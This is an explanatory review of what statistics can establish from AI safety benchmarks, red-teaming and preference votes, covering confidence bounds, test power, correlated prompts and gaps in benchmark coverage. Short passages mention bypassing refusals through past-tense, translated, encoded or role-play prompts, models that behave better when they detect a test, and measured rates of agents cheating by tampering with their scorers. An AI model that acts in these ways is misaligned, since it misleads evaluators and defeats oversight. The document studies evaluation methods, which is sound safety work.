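# What benchmarks, red-teaming and preference comparisons can establish about AI safety

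## What an evaluation samples, and what a guarantee would require

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models for harmful or dangerous behaviour, usually before their release. Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in a text (the prompt) and produce another in response. Every major AI laboratory now publishes such evaluations, and regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

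Much of this evidence comes from three methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on every model. In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail. In a preference comparison, a rater sees two responses and says which is better or safer.

Benchmarks, red-teaming and preference comparisons all test a very small part of what a model can do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. An evaluation is therefore a sample, and what it can establish depends on how the evaluator drew it.

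### The failure rate

A language model does not usually have one fixed answer to a prompt. It gives a probability to every possible response, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, accordingly treat a model as a random function of its prompt. Any test then involves two draws, first of an input and then of a response. After that a grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether the response counts as a failure. The failure rate combines these steps:

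$$R(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,h(x,y)\,]$$

Here *P* is a distribution of inputs, meaning how often each possible input occurs, and *x* is one input drawn from it. The model at its current settings is π, and *y* is one of its responses to *x*. The grader's verdict *h*(*x*, *y*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each E is an average weighted by probability.

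The inner part of the formula averages the verdict over all the responses the model might give to a single prompt. Jones and colleagues call this average the prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a newly sampled response to the prompt shows the behaviour. The outer part averages these probabilities over all prompts, giving more weight to common ones.

Suppose that 99 inputs in 100 are ordinary questions with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, and that the remaining one is a request for dangerous help with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100. The failure rate is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,000. An evaluator who sends the same model only requests for dangerous help will measure about 1 in 100. Both rates are correct, and they differ by a factor of about 90 because they are averages over different inputs. Kaur concludes more generally that a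 harm rate depends on the model, how the evaluator chose the prompts, what the scoring rule counts as harm and how many responses the evaluator took.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. In its worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the choice of questions contributes 1/12 and the answers contribute 1/6. Asking each question many times shrinks only the second part, so it can remove at most two thirds of the total. To reduce the rest, the evaluator needs more questions.

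### Test inputs and real inputs

*Q* is the test distribution, from which the evaluator draws inputs, and *P* is still the deployment distribution, the inputs the model receives in real use. A test estimates *R*(*Q*), but whoever decides on a release wants to know *R*(*P*).

The gap between *R*(*Q*), the risk on test inputs, and *R*(*P*), the risk on real ones, can be arbitrarily large. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and sold to a buyer who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Kaur makes the same argument in symbols. Suppose all the failures lie in a region *A* of the inputs that has almost no weight under *Q* and almost all the weight under *P*. Then *R*(*Q*) is close to zero while *R*(*P*) can be close to one. A clean result under *Q* does not limit *R*(*P*) unless we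 add a linking assumption, a claim that connects behaviour on the test inputs to behaviour on the real ones.

### Three senses of coverage

Evaluators often describe a test as having good or poor coverage, and they can mean quite different things by it.

An evaluation may sample a range of harm types, such as fraud, self-harm or help with weapons. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that an attacker who works within a predefined set of harms will miss any harm outside it, however thorough the search. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only known risks that the designers had defined beforehand. Only 34% explicitly state which risks they cover.

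Coverage may also mean the share of deployment inputs that the test represents. A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts on self-harm and sexual content covers both harm types. But in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that Yu and colleagues use for comparison, sexual content is more than a hundred times as common as self-harm (5.9% versus 0.05%).

It may also mean how much of the model's range of outputs the evaluator has seen for each input. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) contrasts a test's breadth (the number of prompts) with its depth (the number of responses per prompt).

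A benchmark of 500 prompts, with 50 for each of ten harm types and one response per prompt, has good coverage of harm types but minimal depth. If such requests make up 1% of real traffic, the benchmark does not test the other 99%, which might include a patient who asks an innocent question and gets a dangerous drug dose. Because each prompt is tried only once, a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will pass 99.9% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one small model responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries on a single try at its most predictable setting, and to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 random tries. An evaluator could instead collect all 500 responses from one prompt, which would measure that prompt's risk more precisely but leave every other prompt untested.

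### How each method picks its inputs

A benchmark's designers choose the prompts in advance, and every model gets the same ones. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to a student taking an exam. Evaluators usually record a yes-or-no verdict on each response, then calculate a percentage. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes two ways to interpret that percentage. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact items in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions. Neither is a measure of performance in deployment, where users may not send similar questions.

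Red-teamers pick an input because they think it might work. A tester reads a refusal, rewords the request and tries again. Each prompt therefore depends on earlier responses, so the prompts are not independent draws from any fixed *Q*. Red-teaming produces a collection of successful attacks and, increasingly, an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming was traditionally used to find a system's weaknesses, and that its use as a source of numbers is more recent. These numbers depend on the attacker's skill as much as on the model. Trials are also easy to miscount. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert, each shaped by the last, as a single trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or random seed.

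Preference comparisons often let the raters choose the input. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website introduced in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which had gathered over 240,000 votes by the time the paper described it. A visitor writes a prompt, the platform picks two models and hides their names, and the visitor votes that A is better, that B is better, that they tie or that both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The test distribution is therefore whatever visitors choose to type. A vote compares two responses, whereas *h* rates a single response, so a harmful response can win against a worse one. Even a vote of "both are bad" doesn't show whether the responses were dangerous or merely dull. To learn about harm, researchers have to collect something besides the vote. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues,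 2026) reports 26,804 blinded choices by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored responses from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness, with negative scores marking clinically meaningful failures. Those scores, but not the choices alone, can serve as an *h*.

### What a sample can prove

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 520 harmful requests, the number in AdvBench, one of the most widely cited public benchmarks of this sort. The evaluator takes one response to each request, and the grader finds none of them harmful.

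Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an evaluation like a laboratory experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Here they measured zero failures in 520 responses, for these prompts, this model version, these settings and this grader. Chouldechova and colleagues would class that as a descriptive claim. The claim that the model rarely fails on prompts of this kind is inferential, since it generalizes from the sample to a population. The claim that the model is safe is evaluative, and also assumes that the measured quantity is a good indicator of safety.

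What the evidence can establish also depends on the logical form of the claim. An existence claim, such as "this model can give working instructions for a nerve agent", needs only one case, provided that others can reproduce it and the grader got it right. Kaur calculates that if a test procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1 in 100. A run that finds nothing barely changes those odds, because a model that produces the output only very rarely would probably have passed too. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same asymmetry for capabilities in general, where evaluations can show that a model is able to do at least a certain amount, but not that it is able to do no more.

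No finite sample can establish a universal claim such as "this model never gives such instructions". In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing ordinary software is very effective for showing the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Tests of a language model always leave some inputs untried, and the model could also have responded differently to the inputs that were tried. Dijkstra's remedy was to develop a program and a proof of its correctness side by side. This is hard to apply to a language model, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code that a programmer wrote line by line. The difference between "never" and "almost never" matters at scale. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query will produce an average of one harmful output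 a day if it answers a million queries daily.

Rate claims, such as "on inputs from *Q*, fewer than one response in a thousand is harmful", lie between these two. A sample can support such a claim with a calculable degree of confidence, though a single failure does not refute it and a clean run does not prove it. The strongest guarantee testing can offer is a bound on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions.

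### From the test to real use

Kaur lists three conditions that an evaluation must meet before its result says anything about deployment.

An evaluation must include enough trials to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Early drug approvals often took the absence of side effects in small trials as a sign of safety, and Kaur recalls that failures such as thalidomide led to the modern demand for trials of adequate size. This condition is the easiest to meet with money, since an evaluator with a larger budget can write more prompts and sample more responses.

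The test inputs must also represent the deployment inputs, and a larger sample from the same *Q* does not help with this. If the 520 requests are all in English, 5,000 more in English will not show what happens in other languages, and Gaikwad reports harms in a current open-weight model that appear with non-English prompts and that English benchmarks miss. The evaluator needs a linking assumption that others can examine. The simplest is that no input is more than *c* times as common in real use as in the test, which implies that *R*(*P*) is at most *c* × *R*(*Q*). With *c* = 10, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on the test would mean at most 1 in 100 in use. Any particular *c* is hard to defend, because users can type anything, and *c* becomes infinite if they send even one kind of input that the evaluator could never have drawn.

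Finally, the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the exact items in the test. If a developer has trained the model on AdvBench's prompts or close copies of them, 520 refusals might show only that it has learned to refuse certain wordings. Attackers have got past such refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or wrapping it in role-play. Evaluators can check for this problem by rewriting the prompts in these ways and counting how many the model still refuses. The check is less useful if the model detects tests and behaves better during them, because it may also detect that the rewritten prompts are a test.

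Srivastava proves that if a model's failures depend on a feature that test inputs almost never contain, no evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk in deployment. This worst-case result shows that such a model could exist and pass the test, but not how many real models are like that. An evaluator who cannot rule out the possibility will need evidence beyond the test, such as from inspecting the model's internal workings or monitoring it after release.

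## What a count of failures says about the true failure rate

The model that answered 520 harmful requests, once each, without failure could still have a true failure rate above zero on such requests. To see how far above zero, suppose the trials are independent and each fails with probability *p*. One trial then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* trials pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

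A model with a true rate of 5% would get through 520 trials cleanly less than once in 300 billion attempts, so the evaluator can discard that rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would do it 59% of the time, so that rate remains quite possible. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate where a clean run has a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

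With *n* = 520, this gives 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, which is why 0.57% is called the 95% upper confidence bound.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. Kaur traces this shortcut, called the rule of three, to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand on how doctors should interpret a count of zero. Here it gives 3/520, or 0.58%. The evaluator has to double the number of trials to halve the bound.

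The 95% means that an evaluator who always calculates the bound this way will set it below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is under 0.57%, which would also depend on what the evaluator believed before the test. Someone who initially thought every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely would get nearly the same bound, but someone with reason to distrust the model would get a higher one.

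Even a failure rate of 0.57% gives a 44% chance of at least one failure in the next 100 requests. Much larger tests still leave an upper bound above zero. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on templates for school mathematics problems, with an evaluation size of one million. A model with no errors still had an upper bound of 0.00053%. The rule of three would give 0.0003%. The published figure is higher because it matches a stricter standard, a two-sided interval at 99% confidence.

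### When there are some failures

If the grader finds *k* failures instead of none, the usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which applies the same reasoning at both ends. The upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025$$

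One failure in 520 gives a two-sided 95% interval from 0.005% to 1.07% for the true failure rate. The ends differ by a factor of about 200, so a reader can learn very little from a reported rate of "0.2%" alone. For zero failures in 520, the upper end of the two-sided interval is 0.71%, compared with a one-sided bound of 0.57%, because the two-sided interval splits its 5% allowance for error between both ends. Either figure is legitimate if the evaluator says which one it is.

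### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Engineers found this limit long before language models existed. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing could not establish the reliability demanded of life-critical software, such as one failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. If a program has run for some period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

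Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made the calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car was no worse, its makers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

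A language model can answer thousands of prompts at once, so evaluators can run trials much faster than a car can accumulate miles. But they may need to show that failures are equally rare. The table, from Kaur's calculations, gives the chance that a model with a given true failure rate will produce no failures.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
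| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur calls these false-certification probabilities. The name fits only if the evaluator would have rejected the true failure rate, because a rate of 1 in 100,000 may be acceptable for mild rudeness but not for nerve agents. To keep the probability under 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts for a true rate of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

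### Comparing two models

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes far more data than bounding the failure rate of a single model. Suppose the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one 0.5%. On 520 prompts each, the old model would fail about 5.2 times on average and the new one 2.6 times. The expected gap is 2.6 failures, but chance alone makes the gap vary by about 2.8 (one standard deviation) from one run to the next, so the safer model could easily have more failures in a given run.

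A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. In Kaur's simulations, a benchmark the size of AdvBench has 22.6% power to detect this halving. A benchmark the size of HarmBench, another widely used set, which has 400 prompts, has 18.7% power. To reach the customary 80%, the evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model. At that size, the expected failure counts are about 37 and 18, and the gap between them is two and a half times its standard deviation. The estimate of 3,679 assumes a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A test that can also detect a deterioration requires 4,670 prompts per model.

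Kaur's calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. If both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt, which removes some of the noise and reduces the number of prompts needed. Even so, a 520-prompt benchmark can be much too small to show that a model's failure rate has halved since the previous version, even when it is large enough to show that the rate is below 1%.

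### How far a clean run should shift belief

Kaur's main analysis concerns how much a result should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at some worrying rate *p* or that it fails at a fraction *r* of that rate. Kaur usually sets *r* to 0.5, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is its probability under the worse hypothesis divided by its probability under the better one:

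$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose a reader thinks a model's true failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so the reader would multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Its probability would barely change, falling from 50% to 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate would fall from 50% to 7%.

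Kaur's two theorems follow from this formula. Let τ be the factor by which a clean run has to multiply the odds before it counts as useful evidence, and *N* the largest number of independent trials that the evaluator can afford. There is then a boundary rate:

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

The first theorem is that some feasible number of clean trials will be enough for any harm more frequent than this boundary. The second is that no feasible number will be enough for any rarer harm, however varied the prompts. With 100,000 trials, *r* = 0.5 and a requirement that the odds fall by half, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000.

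The requirement τ should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. A run with no failures must cut those odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

The boundary in the second theorem, which Kaur describes as an impossibility result, depends on the number of trials. With a million trials, as in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, it would be ten times lower. Those trials were easier to score, though, because a program can check a school mathematics answer, while a person or a model has to judge whether a response is harmful. Kaur also points out two other ways to move the boundary. A stricter scoring rule that counts borderline responses as failures raises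 the measured rate, and a skilled attacker may separate safe models from unsafe ones in far fewer trials than a fixed list of prompts.

### One failure against a clean run

The same method gives the weight of a single failure. If one of the 520 responses is harmful, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n-1}$$

If the two candidate failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, a larger change than a clean run would have made in the other direction. A clean run becomes stronger evidence as the higher rate increases. The two results are equally strong when the higher rate is ln(1/*r*) / (2*n*(1 − *r*)), where *n* is the number of prompts and *r* is the lower rate divided by the higher. For 520 prompts and a lower rate half the higher one, this is about 1 in 750. Kaur concludes that a clean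 run is the stronger evidence above this rate. At 1%, its log likelihood ratio is 1.4 times that of a single failure in magnitude.

If the worse model fails 1% of the time, it should fail about five times in 520, and the better model two or three times. A single failure is fewer than either hypothesis predicts, so it is evidence for the better model. At 1%, both of the results Kaur compares, a clean run and a single failure, therefore count in the model's favour. A single failure counts against the model only when the worrying rate is less than twice the crossing rate, or about 1 in 375. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the worrying rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

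The choice of *r* also matters a lot. A developer who says that a model cannot help with nerve agents is claiming that it almost never does, which is a much stronger claim than that it helps half as often as before. The next table changes only the better hypothesis, keeping the worrying rate at 0.1% and the benchmark at 520 prompts.

| Better hypothesis | Half the rate | A hundredth of the rate | Zero |
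|---|---|---|---|
| A clean run divides the odds of the worse hypothesis by | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| One failure multiplies them by | 1.54 | 60 | no limit |
| Clean prompts needed to cut them tenfold | 4,602 | 2,325 | 2,302 |
| Worrying rate at which a clean run and one failure weigh the same | 1 in 750 | 1 in 224 | none |

The theorems still hold fairly well after this change. The factor 1/(1 − *r*) falls from 2 to 1, which halves both the required number of prompts and the boundary rate, a small shift when the rates span several powers of ten. But there is no longer a crossing point, because one genuine failure disproves a rate of exactly zero, and no clean run, however long, is evidence that strong. Kaur's finding that a clean run can be the stronger evidence therefore applies to claims of improvement, such as that a chatbot gives bad advice less often than it used to, but not to claims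 that failures never happen.

### Calling a dangerous capability absent

Some claims of absence can still be tested if "absent" means rarer than a stated threshold. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, takes this approach. It was presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The evaluator first chooses a threshold *p*₀, then assumes that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at least that often. The evaluator may reject this assumption only if a count of successes that low or lower would be improbable at *p*₀, for example with less than a 5% chance. The test is one-sided because only a low count can support the claim of absence.

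With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the evaluator needs 2,995 trials without a success, by the rule of three. But a test that allows no successes can fail safe models. A model whose true rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would fail 26% of the time. If the evaluator instead plans about 4,740 trials and allows one success, the same model passes 92% of the time, and the risk of passing a model at the threshold stays at 5%. The evaluator must choose this plan before testing, because extending a 2,995-trial test to 4,740 trials after seeing one success raises that risk to nearly 8%.

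Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose stopping early, based on a method that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview of testing systems by simulation, explains the method. The tester picks two rates, updates the likelihood ratio between them after every trial, and stops when the ratio passes an upper or a lower limit. The limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, a 5% risk of passing the worse model and a 20% risk of failing the better one, the test ends in the model's favour when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05, or 16. A model that never succeeds reaches that limit after 3,079 trials, about a third fewer than the 4,740 of the fixed plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report needing up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

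*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which examines the same method for automated driving, warns that a test tuned to finish after very few miles will fail many systems that meet the requirement.

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities at once, and each test adds another chance of error. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. For ten capabilities, each test gets 0.5% instead of 5%, and the number of clean trials needed at a threshold of 1 in 1,000 rises from 2,995 to 5,296 per capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a less strict correction, due to Simes. An evaluator needs no correction if their only claim is that all ten capabilities are absent, and they make it only when all ten tests pass. If that claim is false, at least one capability is above its threshold, and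 the test for that capability had at most a 5% chance of passing.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were based on too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

Even a sound bound for single attempts may be a poor guide to the risk from a model that can try repeatedly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent at each one, because full successes are too rare to observe. Suppose there are four milestones, and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim, with 97.5% confidence,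 that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, they support that claim for only 10 attempts. With a chance *p* at each of *k* milestones and a budget of *B* attempts, the probability of finishing is roughly *Bp*ᵏ in the first case and (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*! in the second. The second grows much faster with *B*. Both results also assume that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared starting points, which the test does not check.

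### Prompts that resemble each other

All the calculations so far treat trials as independent, but benchmark designers often write a few dozen templates and fill in the details, or paraphrase the same request several times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the tenth version adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

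$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here *m* is the number of trials in each family, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts in the same family. ρ is 0 if verdicts in the same family are no more alike than verdicts from different families, and 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size, *n*_eff, is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. If 520 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 274. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the effective sample size is 153.

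Using 274 in the rule of three raises the bound from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur cautions that this substitution is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate and those rates vary around an average. For families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 0.8%. Both bounds are above 0.57%, so a test with no failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when results within a family are correlated.

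A harder problem is that a clean run gives no information about ρ. If every verdict is "safe", the evaluator cannot tell how strongly verdicts within a family are correlated, and must either get ρ from another source or assume the worst case. In that case, all ten versions in a family always get the same verdict, so the 520 prompts amount to 52 trials and the upper bound rises to 5.6%, about ten times the original figure.

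Repeated responses to the same prompt are correlated for the same reason. In Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 4 in 328 is 0.33% to 3.09%, which is a useful estimate of the failure rate per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five per prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was bad, there could have been from 4 bad responses (0.24%) to 20 (1.2%). The card does not give the number. For one of the four prompts, according to the card, about half the responses were affected, which suggests a strong correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,640 responses would carry as much information as 547 independent ones.

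Test sizes have grown since then. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which another model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. If a kind never appeared in 4,100 independent sessions, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.07%. If the sessions came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only as much information as about 1,200 independent sessions, and the bound would rise to about 0.25%.

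### Are the test items a sample?

An evaluator also has to decide whether the failure rate describes only the benchmark's own items or, like NIST's generalized accuracy, the wider population of items. NIST's full guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), shows that the two need different error bars. The common formula divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, and it gives valid intervals for the wider population. These intervals are too wide for the benchmark itself, because its questions are fixed and only the responses vary. NIST compared 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs may differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

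The two interpretations can give very different results for the 520 clean responses. If the model is set to always give the same response to the same prompt, its failure rate on those 520 prompts is exactly zero, unless the grader missed a failure. The 0.57% bound then applies only to the wider population of prompts, and only if the 520 are a random sample of it. Nobody drew AdvBench's prompts at random from a list of all harmful requests, so treating them as a random sample is an assumption. If responses to the same prompt can vary, the bound also holds for the average failure rate on the 520 fixed prompts, however they were chosen.

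NIST suggests a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates how difficult each question is. It separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. In NIST's examples it often gives narrower intervals than simpler methods, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also needs some failures, so it suits ordinary accuracy tests better than a safety test in which the AI never fails.

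The choice matters for results published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

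Faisal also gives an interval for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. It is narrow enough to separate Opus 5.5 clearly from Grok 4.7, but not from Gemini 4 Neon, whose 8.0% is also uncertain. The order of the top two models means little, because an evaluator would need about 13,000 independent runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.8% and 1.1%.

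An average of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or from one that cheats in 20% of runs in a single scenario and never in the other 24. More runs of each scenario would distinguish these cases and narrow the interval for the 25 scenarios. They would be less useful for predicting how often the model will cheat on a company's own tasks, because that depends more on the number of scenarios tested. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of such tasks and a model never cheated in any of them, it could still cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios.

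## Which behaviours safety benchmarks test and which they leave out

Benchmark designers list the harms they want to test, write or collect prompts for each, discard unsuitable prompts and choose a scoring rule. Each step leaves some behaviours out, and the resulting prompts are rarely a random sample of what users might type.

### From a list of harms to a score

HarmBench covers seven kinds of harm. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) counts 100 usable prompts on copyright, 67 on cybercrime, 65 on misinformation, 63 on illegal activities, 56 on chemical and biological harm, 25 on harassment and 22 on general harm. Copyright therefore counts four times as much as harassment in a model's overall score, and harms outside these seven kinds do not affect the score.

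About half of the prompts are direct requests for something harmful, a quarter put the request inside a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. These prompts can show whether a model refuses someone who openly wants harmful help, but not whether it gives a dangerous answer to an innocent question. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68% use single exchanges, which miss any harm that builds up over a long conversation, such as a chatbot gradually coming to agree with a user's delusions.

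Filtering a benchmark's prompts can remove the ones that matter most. Kaur gives the example of a Chinese-language subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. The subset leaves out questions with highly sensitive keywords because the filters on commercial models would have interfered with them.

Other filters make a benchmark harder. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new prompts from records of real AI incidents, tries them on a panel of models and favours those on which the models disagree. It measures disagreement as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that pass, so the score is highest when half of them pass and zero when all pass or all fail. This is a sensible way to rank models, but the failure rate on the chosen prompts no longer estimates the rate on the original pool. A prompt that every model fails may reveal the most serious problem, yet it scores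 zero for disagreement, so its selection depends on the separate credit given for difficulty.

Most benchmarks of harmful requests count a refusal as a pass, so a model that refuses everything would get full marks. This rule would also pass refusals that are poor responses, such as refusing a suicidal user who asks for help.

### A review of 210 benchmarks

Yu and colleagues read English-language papers on safety benchmarks in batches and coded each benchmark by hand. New batches stopped showing new patterns after 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. They sorted the benchmarks by whether evaluators are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. Of the 210, 170 (81%) test only predefined known risks. Another 33 test for new forms of risks that people already expect, such as new ways around a model's refusals. Five test problems that are well documented elsewhere in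 machine learning but that safety testers tend to overlook, and only two could reveal something completely unforeseen.

Reading until no new patterns appear is a good way to find which kinds of flaw exist, but it is less reliable for estimating how common each one is, so the 81% describes these 210 benchmarks better than the whole field. The figure is also partly a result of how benchmarks are made, because designers can only write a fixed test for a harm they have already thought of. Evaluators seem to know this. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) reported that developers, government bodies and outside testers shared the belief that existing evaluations could only spot-check their area of risk.

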